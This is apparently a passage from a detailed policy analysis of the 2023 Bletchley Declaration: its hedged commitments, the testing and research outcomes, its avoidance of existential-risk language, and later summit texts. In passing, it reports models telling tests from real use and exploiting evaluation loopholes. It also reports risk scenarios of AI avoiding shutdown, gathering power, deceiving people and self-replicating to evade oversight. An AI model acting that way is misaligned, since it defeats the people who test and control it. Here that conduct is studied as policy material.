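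The fourth paragraph warns of catastrophic harm, but in it the governments only express concern and affirm that a better understanding of the risks is urgent. They first "resolve" to do something in the fifth paragraph, which ends with a qualified promise to act on those risks.

### The undertakings, one by one

The table lists each thing the governments resolved to do, followed by the two points of their agenda for "addressing frontier AI risk".

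| Undertaking | Who acts | Main qualifiers | How anyone could tell it had not been done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve: work together to ensure safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible AI | All the countries, jointly | "Through existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" | Only if cooperation stopped everywhere |
| Resolve: intensify, sustain and broaden cooperation on frontier risks, in order to identify, understand and act on them | All the countries, with others that join | They act only "as appropriate"; existing forums count | No new country joins, or joint work shrinks |
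| Resolve: support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety | All the countries; researchers do the work | The network "encompasses and complements" existing collaboration | No network exists, or most of the countries are outside it |
| Resolve: sustain an inclusive global dialogue | All the countries | The dialogue "engages" existing forums | Meetings stop and no other forum takes over |
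| Resolve: continue research on frontier AI safety | "We", with no division of labour | None | Only if all such research ended |
| Agenda, first point: identify risks of shared concern and build a shared, evidence-based understanding of them | All the countries, jointly | "In the context of a wider global approach" | No joint assessment appears, or it lapses |
| Agenda, second point: build risk-based policies | Each country for itself | "Respective"; "as appropriate"; "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" | A country has no policy at all, though it could say its circumstances require none |

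All four "resolve" sentences contain the phrase "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", so a government can count work it already does at the United Nations or the OECD as meeting its commitments. The phrase may also have reassured countries that did not want the summit to compete with those bodies.

The declaration uses the word "appropriate" nine times, including where the governments resolved "to identify, understand and as appropriate act". Under this wording, they would identify and understand the risks in any case, but each could decide whether acting was appropriate.

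The commitments to "sustain" and "continue" are easy to meet because they cover things already under way. The commitment to "broaden" is harder because it requires someone new to join, and the official page records only one addition, New Zealand. The 2024 meeting is the easiest promise to check, but the governments said only that they looked forward to it, not that they resolved to hold it.

The second agenda point has the most qualifiers, probably because it comes closest to domestic law. According to Milligan and Deutsch, the October draft of this point referred to "clear evaluation metrics", meaning measures of what a model can do and how dangerous that is. The final text has "appropriate evaluation metrics" instead. Whether a metric is appropriate depends on who is judging, whereas anyone can test whether it is clear, for example by checking whether two laboratories get the same result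 from it.

There is still a case for the change, because a metric can be clear and useless. The number of biology questions a model answers correctly is easy to count, but it may be a poor guide to whether the model could help a novice make a weapon. The signatories also had no good metrics to promise. Even in February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

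### What the declaration asks of developers

In the seventh paragraph, the governments affirm that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring its safety, including through evaluations, safety testing systems and "other appropriate measures". They also encourage "all relevant actors" to be transparent and accountable about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities.

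"Ensuring" is a demanding word, since a company that finds a serious danger in testing and releases the model anyway has not ensured its safety. But the governments did not say which tests a company should run, who should judge the results or what result should stop a release. They encouraged only "context-appropriate" transparency about companies' plans, and did not say to whom a company should be accountable.

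The declaration does not bind companies, because only governments and the EU agreed to it. Even a binding treaty would normally oblige only the states that joined it, and each state would then have to impose duties on companies through its own law. The governments did not promise to do that here. They affirmed that the responsibility exists and encouraged openness, but they used "resolve" only for their own cooperation. They came closest to promising regulation in the second agenda point, which includes "increased transparency by private actors" among the things that national policies should cover.

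The draft was not much stricter than the final text. Officials replaced "dangerous" with "harmful" and seem to have widened the group of developers who bear the responsibility. The draft assigned it to developers of "unusually powerful" capabilities, while the final text assigns it to all developers of frontier capabilities, "in particular" for the unusually powerful systems.

According to the chair's summary, several participants at the summit thought companies' voluntary commitments would need "a legal or regulatory footing in due course". The declaration does not include that suggestion.

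Companies have done much of what the paragraph calls for, but probably not because of the declaration. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published safety policies on 27 October 2023, five days before the declaration came out. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers voluntarily committed to writing safety frameworks, documents that set out how a company will manage risks as its models improve. Ritchie and colleagues note that these commitments drew on frameworks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, but most risk management is still voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it law.

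### What was agreed beside the declaration

On 2 November the UK, as chair, published two further statements. Every country present supported the one on a scientific report, but only some joined the one on testing.

Bengio's report was to bring together existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. In the UK government's statement *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries agreed to support the report, and Britain undertook to provide the secretariat. An advisory panel would include representatives of the attending countries. The report would make no policy recommendations, which presumably made it easier for governments to agree. The statement presents the report as part of the declaration's commitment to a shared understanding of risk. Mexico is the only country that the statement lists and the declaration does not.

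The statement on testing came from ten countries, the EU and ten companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain, but not China, India or Brazil. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI.

This text goes well beyond the declaration. The governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. The tests should cover dangers to national security, public safety and society. Governments would also share results, when it was safe, with other countries where companies planned to release the model.

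But the verbs are hardly firmer than the declaration's. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in testing, and they "will plan to collaborate", which commits them only to making a plan. The British used stronger terms in the chair's summary, where they wrote that countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. In the statement itself, governments only recognise a role in seeing that external tests happen. A UK government press release presented the agreement as a move away from leaving judgements about safety solely to the companies, which is a fair description of the direction agreed.

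The two agreements are easy to confuse. AI companies joined the testing statement, but Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) quotes the declaration's words on catastrophic harm and then reports that the companies "also signed on to the non-binding agreement".

Britain and the United States also each announced an AI safety institute to test models and do research. Neither institute resulted from the declaration. Sunak had promised the British one in his speech of 26 October, before the declaration was public. Vice-President Harris announced the American one on 1 November, and Axios linked it to a commitment President Biden had already made. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* lists both institutes among the summit's major tangible outcomes.

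Some British officials had reportedly hoped for a single international hub for testing models, but the summit did not create one. According to the testing statement, the British institute would help other countries develop their own testing capability. This left each government in charge of testing its own companies' models, which must have suited the US government, since most of the leading developers were American.

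### Follow-through: the meetings

The governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, with Britain as co-chair. The plan to meet existed before the declaration, which only recorded it. Britain had wanted a meeting every six months since at least October 2023. SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) reported on the day the declaration was published that South Korea would host a summit within six months and France another about a year later.

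The summits soon became less frequent. The Paris summit took place in February 2025, nine months after Seoul, and the next, in India, a year later. China declined to sign the Seoul declaration, according to Ritchie and colleagues, but signed the Paris one.

By 2026 the most inclusive dialogue on AI was at the United Nations. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Signatories could cite this as fulfilling their promise to sustain an "inclusive global dialogue", because the clause allows for existing forums and other initiatives. But the UN runs the dialogue, and there is no record that it came from Bletchley.

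### The research network

An international network now exists, but it grew out of the testing group. At Seoul, the same ten countries and the EU agreed to bring their publicly backed institutes together. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) opens by citing the Bletchley summit and the testing statement, but not the declaration.

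The institutes formed the network in November 2024. In their *Mission Statement*, they planned to work on "technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance", which meant bringing their methods closer together. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya had not been part of the testing group. Germany and Italy had been, but they are not listed separately from the EU.

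In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the group's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

The British and American institutes also dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). In June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed his the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), it would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. Nothing in the declaration prohibited these changes. The signatories had promised policies that might differ with "national circumstances", which include a new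 administration.

The work has continued under the new names. The network met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time it completed its first guidance on best practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which advises independent evaluators on defining what a test is for, choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. It also covers "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, so that a poor result reflects the model's limits and not a badly designed test. The guidance is the closest the governments have come to shared "appropriate evaluation metrics", but it does not require anyone to run tests.

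Testing before release has also become more common. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that the renamed American centre would evaluate unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) adds that 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had been renegotiated and were still in force. All five companies had joined the testing statement at Bletchley, so the practice matches the 2023 plan. But the American government attributed the new terms to its commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan.

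The declaration therefore preceded the network but was not its main cause. The network also falls short of the declaration's own standard of being "internationally inclusive", since it has only nine of the 28 original countries. The signatories could reply that they promised only to support a network that would include other collaborations, and that this group is one of them.

### The International AI Safety Report

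The scientific report is the outcome most plausibly traced to the declaration. The hosts had promised to publish it before the next summit, in Seoul, but only an interim version was ready by then. The first full edition came out under a new title, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. A second edition followed in February 2026.

The second edition had more than 100 expert contributors. It attributes its mandate to "world leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit", not to the declaration in particular. Britain was already proposing the report in October. The declaration and the report were parts of one British plan, and Britain could probably have commissioned such a report without the declaration. The declaration added a stated aim of a shared understanding of risk, which every government present had accepted.

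The declaration still influences what the report covers. The 2026 edition quotes its statement that particular risks arise at the "frontier" to explain why the report concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable systems. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered. The hosts had asked for a "narrowly defined scope" in 2023.

The advisory panel has drawn much broader participation than the network. Twenty-seven of the 28 original signatory countries, including China, nominated experts to it, as did the EU, Mexico and New Zealand. The exception was the United States, which commented on earlier drafts of the report but, according to Bengio, declined to sign the final version. Nominating an expert is a modest step, since the report does not claim to represent any government's views.

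### Vague promises and working institutions

Qiu and Cheng, who found that AI governance texts tend to use nouns rather than verbs, also explain how vague wording causes problems later. Many of the texts require human oversight of AI but describe it only in general terms. The organisation running a system then has to decide how much oversight is enough, and different organisations reach different answers. The problem is worse internationally, because a text's interpreters in one country may not share the assumptions of its drafters in another. Qiu and Cheng see binding treaties, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, as a crucial way to reach a more stable consensus.

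The second agenda point, for example, includes "increased transparency by private actors" but doesn't say that anyone will increase it. To rewrite the phrase with a verb, the drafters would have had to decide which companies must publish what, for whom and by when. California's legislators later answered those questions in SB 53, whose requirements are specific enough for a company to violate.

The "resolve" sentences are full of verbs, including "intensify", "broaden" and "support", but they are just as hard to enforce as the sentences that rely on nouns. The governments did not say how much cooperation they had in 2023 or how much more they wanted, so nobody can measure whether they intensified it.

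Defenders of such texts reply that a first agreement should not be judged by whether it can be enforced. Qiu and Cheng make part of this argument themselves, suggesting that the broad consensus on AI safety could become the basis for future treaties. They borrow the term "incipient law" from the legal sociologist Philip Selznick for claims that are not yet law but are likely to gain legal recognition in time. According to Ritchie and colleagues, nobody disputed that the summit had begun "an iterative process of consensus-building".

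The history since 2023 partly supports the reply. The network is evidence against it, because a smaller group created the network using a more specific text. The scientific report is evidence in its favour. The promise to build a shared understanding was undemanding enough for both China and the United States to make, and nearly all the countries that made it still send experts. Vagueness may also have helped the work survive changes of government. When the United States turned its institute towards commercial AI, it had no precise international duty to repudiate, and it stayed in the network.

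## How far the text stops short of existential risk

The words "existential", "extinction" and "humanity" do not appear in the Bletchley Declaration. "Human" occurs eight times, in phrases such as "human rights" and "human-centric", and never refers to the species as a whole. The governments warned of catastrophic harm without specifying who would suffer it or whether those harmed could recover. That same week, people at and around the summit, including the British prime minister, used the words the declaration left out.

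### Five texts in eight days

On 25 October 2023 the UK Government Office for Science published *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), one of three papers on risk that Britain issued before the summit. Sunak gave his speech on AI the next day. On 31 October a group of Western and Chinese scientists released a joint statement, reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The declaration came out on 1 November, along with the UK government's summaries of that day's eight roundtables, including one on loss of control.

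| Text | Who stood behind it | How close it comes to existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration, 1 November | 28 countries and the EU | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Annex on future risks, 25 October | The Government Office for Science; "not a statement of government policy" | "Insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat, which many experts think highly unlikely |
| Summary of the loss-of-control roundtable, 1 November | Britain as chair of the summit, not as government policy | Existential threat not ruled out; a pause in some development is possible |
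| Sunak's speech, 26 October | The British prime minister | In extreme cases, "humanity could lose control of AI completely" |
| Scientists' statement, 31 October | 19 named individuals | AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades" |

No government except Britain had any part in issuing the last four, and Britain itself disclaimed two of them as policy.

The annex raises the possibility of a greater harm than the declaration does, but makes a weaker claim about whether the danger is real. In the declaration, the governments asserted that there is potential for catastrophe. In the annex, the Government Office for Science only declined to rule out existential risk, which is a low bar because the evidence is insufficient to rule out a great many things.

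More than 50 experts contributed to the annex, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Demis Hassabis and academics in law and ethics. It describes several ways AI might cause a catastrophic or existential outcome. A self-improving system might harm people in pursuing its goals and avoid being switched off. One company might get so far ahead that its model controlled several key systems, which then failed in unexpected ways. Or a gradual handover of control might leave people "irreversibly dependent" on AI. The officials argued that to pose an existential threat, a model would need some control over something like weapons or finance, and the ability to defeat people's countermeasures. Many experts saw few plausible routes to that. The declaration's phrase about "alignment with human intent" covers why a self-improving system might behave this way, but the governments did not mention where such a failure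 might lead.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired the roundtable on loss of control. According to the UK government's summary, current models posed no existential risk, and it was unclear whether anyone could ever build systems that would substantially evade human control. The summary's next sentence, about future AI, repeats the annex almost word for word, including the phrase "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". Officials evidently reused a sentence published a week earlier, so it is poor evidence that the delegates reached this view themselves.

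The summary suggests greater restrictions on "some aspects of frontier AI development", or potentially a pause, so that people could enjoy the benefits of existing AI while work on safety continued. It adds that such measures would depend on governments' ability to stop "bad actors" from getting round them. The annex's discussion of existential risk contains nothing similar, so the idea more likely came from the participants. The summary doesn't record who proposed it.

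Sunak himself went further than the declaration. In a speech on 26 October, he read out the whole sentence that makes up the Statement on AI Risk, according to the UK government's text, including the word "extinction", which British officials had left out of their summary in June. He placed a complete loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and noted that some experts thought it would never happen. He said it was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", and Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* opened with that reassurance. But he also argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were giving the warning themselves.

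The scientists had met earlier that month at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the meeting. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), by FAR.AI, the non-profit that organised the meeting, lists human extinction among the outcomes the meeting was meant to help prevent. The joint statement uses "existential risk" instead. Its Chinese version is stronger than the English one because it uses *jiang*, which normally means "will", where the English has "may pose".

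The signatures show that the term was not taboo for prominent Chinese scientists. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the statement and chaired a summit roundtable the day after its release. HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, whose staff had briefed Clifford's party on AI risks, also signed the statement. Their signatures did not commit the Chinese government. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*, wrote that the statement was not "the official Chinese line just yet", though he thought it might indicate where that line was going.

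*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) describes the Chinese scholars who had voiced such concerns as an "influential minority". Wasil and Durgin searched for statements acknowledging extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common the view was. It includes a later statement from the same series of scientists' meetings, which warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity". The phrase resembles the declaration's "serious, even catastrophic", but goes further, from "catastrophic" to "existential".

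### Existential for whom?

Even governments willing to use the word "existential" would have had to agree on what it meant. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the roundtable on AI's integration into society. The UK government's summary of it describes the societal risks of known frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The same document also reports that current models pose no existential risk. Both statements can be true only if "existential" means something different in each. A day later, the UK government's summary of the whole summit described the threat to democracy, human rights and equality as "urgent" rather than "existential".

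Harris also used "existential" more broadly in her London speech on 1 November. After explaining why people call AI-designed bioweapons an existential threat, she described an old man who loses his health insurance and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same question about democracy. She was objecting to vocabulary that ranked one class of danger above the others.

If the declaration had used "existential", delegations could easily have asked to add threats of their own. "Extinction" would have been clearer, since nobody uses it for minor harms, but that clarity would have left governments that accepted it little room to interpret it later.

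### The October draft and the missing word

The strongest word in the draft passages that Milligan and Deutsch quoted was already "catastrophic", and none of them contains "existential". These published excerpts therefore do not support the idea that British officials put existential risk into the draft and more cautious governments took it out.

The excerpts are better evidence than usual of what the draft lacked, because two reporters writing about how grave a warning Sunak wanted would very likely have quoted a graver word if the draft had one. A version from September or early October may have included such a word, but nothing from that period is public.

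The excerpts do show that officials later removed the clause about AI systems seeking influence. That clause described one way people might lose control, whereas "existential" would have described how bad the result could be. It also resembled the annex's description of a misaligned model that gathers power. Someone worried about extinction might reasonably regret the loss of the clause more than the absence of the word "existential", because a government that accepts that AI systems might seek influence has something definite to test for.

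### "A potentially catastrophic risk to humanity"

Some press coverage added wording that the governments had left out. In the Guardian article *World powers sign joint declaration warning AI poses 'catastrophic' risk*, Stacey and Milmo (2023) reported that Britain, the United States, the EU and China had agreed that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The trade site Silicon UK used nearly the same words.

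The reporters added "to humanity", which is not in the declaration, and applied to AI in general a sentence that concerns frontier models. Their summary is fair if a risk to humanity means one that people everywhere face, since the governments did call many AI risks "inherently international". But many readers would take it to mean that the human species is in danger, a claim the governments did not agree to.

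The Japan Times (2023) was more careful, attributing the warning of an "existential threat" to some technology executives and political leaders. It also reported that China had agreed to work with other countries to manage the risk from AI.

In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter pointed out that the declaration stopped short of "mentioning or directly alluding to" an AI takeover or a risk that everyone would die. The commenter still found the wording slightly better than expected and gave it "maybe B+".

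### A stricter test

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had published much stricter criteria for judging the summit before it took place. Their October 2023 paper now circulates with a later date and only Miotti's name, as Miotti (2025), *Taking control*. It sorts the possible outcomes into insufficient, adequate and excellent. An adequate outcome required everyone attending to acknowledge a risk of extinction and agree in principle on what should follow from it.

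| Required for "adequate" | What the declaration has |
|---|---|
| All attendees acknowledge that continued frontier AI development poses an extinction risk | Potential for "catastrophic" harm; no mention of extinction |
| Major governments must act to limit scaling, the building of ever larger and more autonomous systems | No limit; the agenda assumes that capabilities will "continue to increase" |
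| Developers must prove very advanced AI safe before they develop or deploy it | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, with no requirement of proof |
| An international regime for frontier AI becomes a priority of the summits | Cooperation through "existing international fora" and future summits |

The declaration meets none of these conditions, so the outcome was insufficient by this standard. Most of the paper's description of an insufficient outcome also fits, including voluntary measures, a lack of enforcement and continued scaling with no agreed end. But the description also includes governments failing to agree on common principles, which is too harsh because they did agree on some loose ones.

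The standard was very demanding. Miotti wanted governments to prohibit the development of AI above 10^24 operations, roughly the size of ChatGPT by the paper's estimate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had already used about twenty times as much to train GPT-4. No government at Bletchley is known to have proposed such a limit. Even the condition about acknowledging the risk was strict, because attendees had to agree that AI development "poses" an extinction risk. British officials had only declined to rule out an existential threat, and the scientists wrote that AI "may pose" one.

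People with similar fears could judge the summit differently. Miotti was affiliated with Conjecture, an AI safety company whose chief executive, Connor Leahy, had been outspoken about existential threats from AI. Leahy told Perrigo that Britain had "done something really phenomenal". He was praising the discussions and the seniority of the attendees, and saw the summit as a place where "the groundwork gets laid". Miotti and Wasil were grading the agreements, so their criticism was compatible with his praise.

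### Does "catastrophic" already include extinction?

The most generous reading is that the governments left out nothing of substance, since extinction would be a catastrophe and the declaration sets no upper limit on the harm. On this reading, "catastrophic" was the strongest word that such a varied group would accept.

Australia's recent history gives this some support. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, an Australian commenter recalled that Ed Husic, the minister who represented Australia at Bletchley, had dismissed concerns about catastrophic risk in a June 2023 newspaper article. In August, a senior adviser to his department compared regulating the risks of advanced AI to the Wright brothers planning rules for a colony on Mars. Less than three months later, Australia accepted the word "catastrophic". The commenter belonged to a community that had been lobbying on the subject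 and was hardly neutral, but if the account is right, that government would have found "existential" hard to accept.

In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, called the declaration an important step and welcomed an international consensus on "the potential for catastrophic harms". He did not mention that the declaration leaves out the word "existential".

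The problem with this judgement is that a government can accept the Declaration's sentence on harm without believing that extinction is possible, even though extinction would be a catastrophic harm. Similarly, a doctor who warns of serious side effects has not told the patient that the drug may be fatal.

Without the negotiating record, no one can test the claim that no stronger word was available. Nothing public shows that Britain asked for a stronger word and was refused.

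### What the omission cost

Those who regret the omission can argue that it matters because people could not correct their mistakes after an existential catastrophe. Survivors of a pandemic or a long power cut can work out what went wrong and change the rules. Extinction would leave no survivors, and a permanent loss of control might leave people alive but unable to put things right. Miotti concludes that governments cannot wait until such a risk has become real before they intervene, and that developers should therefore have to show in advance that their systems are safe.

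Irreversibility also affects how seriously to take a small probability. Wasil and Durgin quote the American congressman Don Beyer, who argued that a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity was too much to ignore. That chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, before counting the future generations who would never be born. The same chance of a disaster that kills a million people amounts to a thousand expected deaths. The word "catastrophic" covers both disasters, so a ministry that relies on the declaration's wording can't tell which one to prepare for.

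The declaration does not mention permanence or recovery, although irreversibility was a familiar idea at the summit. The annex mentions irreversible dependence, and the UK government's summary of Yi Zeng's roundtable notes that nobody can withdraw an open-access model once it is released. The governments' answer to frontier risk was to deepen their understanding and act "as appropriate", which suits a danger that people can learn about from experience better than one that might allow no second attempt.

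A stronger word would probably not have led to stronger promises. Soon after reading out the sentence on extinction in his speech, Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. He offered testing, research and an expert panel. The declaration's signatories promised much the same without mentioning extinction. However, the only one of the eight roundtable summaries that mentions a pause is also the one that discusses existential risk to people, which suggests that naming the risk does push people towards stronger measures.

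### What the evidence supported in 2023

One can also defend the omission as correct. The AI systems of 2023 were weak in the ways that mattered most for existential risk. The Government Office for Science reported that AutoGPT, an early attempt at an AI agent that pursues a goal by itself, frequently got stuck in a loop. Leading models still failed at some simple problems. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who then ran Inflection AI, said at the summit that there was no evidence that models of GPT-4's size presented "any significant catastrophic harms, let alone any existential harms" (Perrigo).

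The UK government's annex also notes that many of the experts who expected AI with general human-level abilities to arrive soon had a commercial interest in it, and that independent researchers usually could not examine the models. Both are reasons to distrust the bolder predictions. Governments had good reason not to assert an existential risk that many experts thought very unlikely and nobody knew how to test.

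Some people thought such language would do harm. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argued that believing in an existential risk would "seriously undermine" efforts to develop and adopt AI for beneficial purposes. Experts cited by Computer Weekly objected that speculative catastrophes were already getting too much attention compared with the harm AI was doing at the time. But concern about the risk extended beyond campaigners. In *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, the British Academy and Britain's other national academies asked for systems to deal with both the immediate effects of AI and "longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk".

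The evidence available in 2023 was a strong reason not to state that frontier AI development poses an extinction risk, as Miotti and Wasil wanted, but a much weaker reason to say nothing about existential risk. The governments could have written that nobody could yet rule out an existential threat from future systems, which the evidence supported and Britain published twice in eight days. Other governments might have refused to sign that statement, but for political reasons or out of caution, not because of what researchers knew.

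If Suleyman's remark explained why the declaration leaves out existential risk, it would also count against the word "catastrophic". He said there was no evidence of catastrophic harm from the models of the day, yet 28 countries and the EU agreed that there was potential for it. He was also speaking only of existing models, and expected ones up to a thousand times larger within three or four years. He thought the industry would have to consider a pause "very seriously" at some point in the next five years.

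Defending the wording on the grounds that AI was weak in 2023 also becomes harder as the systems improve. The annex lists abilities that could make an existential threat more likely, including situational awareness, which might lead a model to behave differently in training than in actual use. In 2023 experts disagreed about whether such abilities would emerge unless people designed them. By February 2026, models could more often tell a test from real use, according to the second International AI Safety Report.

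## What later declarations kept of the wording

Governments have issued four main joint texts at the AI summits since Bletchley, and none contains the word "catastrophic". Two came from Seoul in May 2024, one from Paris in February 2025 and one from New Delhi in February 2026. In Seoul, ministers wrote of "severe risks" instead and described loss of control in more detail than the Bletchley Declaration had. The Paris and New Delhi texts do not mention severe harm, loss of control or frontier AI.

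### Agreed language

Diplomats reuse wording that states have already accepted, which they call "agreed language", because nobody has to negotiate it again. The Bletchley drafters did this when they copied the G20's list of concerns about AI. The UN, where the practice is routine, advises delegates in its guidance to start from the final adopted text when they base a draft resolution on an earlier one, because this saves time and improves accuracy.

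According to C-Fam's *The Importance of Consensus at the UN*, wording strictly counts as agreed only if the General Assembly has adopted it by consensus, and a paragraph loses that status if a country enters a reservation on it. C-Fam is not a neutral source, since it campaigns against UN language on abortion and sexuality. But its main example, "sexual and reproductive health", shows that a phrase can last despite opposition. The phrase entered UN policy in 1994 and is still there, although dozens of delegations have objected to it or expressed reservations.

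If a phrase stays in through several negotiations, governments probably support it strongly, or at least don't mind it. Its disappearance is harder to interpret, especially at the AI summits, which have no fixed membership and no rule that a new text must start from the last one. If the host leaves a phrase out of the first draft, it stays out unless another government asks for it back. "Catastrophic" could therefore disappear without any government changing its mind.

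| Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Dropped | Reworded as "severe risks" | Dropped | Dropped |
| "Unintended issues of control" | Dropped | Reworded as a capability or propensity "to evade human oversight" | Dropped | Dropped |
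| "Frontier AI", with a definition | Kept, without a definition | Kept, without a definition | Dropped | Dropped |

### Seoul: "severe" risks and evading oversight

On 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the first Seoul text, which is mildly worded. The UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the version on the British website, refers to "the broad range of risks from AI", almost exactly a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration's fifth paragraph. It recognises a "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, where the Bletchley Declaration had "particularly strong responsibility". Safety also became one of three related goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity.

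Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU went much further the next day. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) includes their statement with the leaders' text. The ministers' statement uses "severe" eight times. The word is probably weaker than "catastrophic", and the ministers made it conditional by writing of risks that would be severe "without appropriate mitigations", so a government could believe that good safeguards would be enough.

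But the ministers were more specific about where the danger might come from. One source they named was a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, which is narrower than the declaration's "deliberate" harm. They did not mention cybersecurity, one of the declaration's two areas of special concern.

The other source was a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". The ministers' examples were getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, and replicating or adapting without human permission. This restored much of what officials had cut from the October 2023 draft, when they replaced a clause about AI systems seeking influence with "unintended issues of control". In Seoul, governments again described what an AI system might do, and "propensity" implies that a system might tend to do these things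 as well as be able to do them.

Of the 28 Bletchley countries, all but Brazil, China and Ireland accepted this passage, and Ireland was still represented through the EU. The evidence is too thin to conclude that China had been the obstacle to the stronger wording in October 2023. The ministers had six more months of research to draw on, including the interim version of the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, and Chinese researchers had themselves raised self-replicating systems with Clifford's party in 2023.

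The ministers also took up how bad a risk must be to count, which the declaration had left open. They planned to identify thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI would be severe, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The British government led its announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, with this plan.

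The ministers' statement uses "frontier AI" thirteen times without defining it. One paragraph refers to "current and frontier AI", as if frontier models did not exist yet. The next refers to "commercially or publicly available frontier AI", which makes sense only if some frontier models already exist. That phrase also excludes any model that a company uses only internally.

### Paris: praise for Bletchley without its content

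The Paris statement of February 2025 is about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The word "risks" occurs once, where governments promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". Disinformation is the only danger still recognisable from the Bletchley Declaration's paragraph on frontier AI. The governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, but did not repeat any of their conclusions.

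A week before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January. Its paragraph on safety is identical to the one in the final text and to the one in the version that EU governments received on 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The French organisers had therefore left out frontier risk well before the delegations arrived, and the final text still omitted it.

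The EU version has a footnote limiting the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The footnote supports the view that the Bletchley signatories were not thinking of their armed forces when they wrote about deliberate harm.

The EU papers also help date the Bletchley text. According to the Council of the European Union, all delegations had voted for the Paris statement by the evening of 6 February. But the final text has a different sentence on governance from the 7 February version. An EU vote is therefore good evidence that officials had nearly finished a text, but it does not rule out later changes.

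Critics of the leaked draft compared it with what governments had accepted before. Transformer noted that France and other countries had recognised "substantial risks" from misuse and issues of control at Bletchley, and that the draft did not mention the thresholds promised in Seoul. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute, said it contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. Andrea Miotti called it "a wasted opportunity to build upon the historic progress" of the two earlier summits. The Bletchley Declaration had fallen short of the standards in Miotti's own 2023 paper, but its reputation seems to have improved in comparison with the Paris text.

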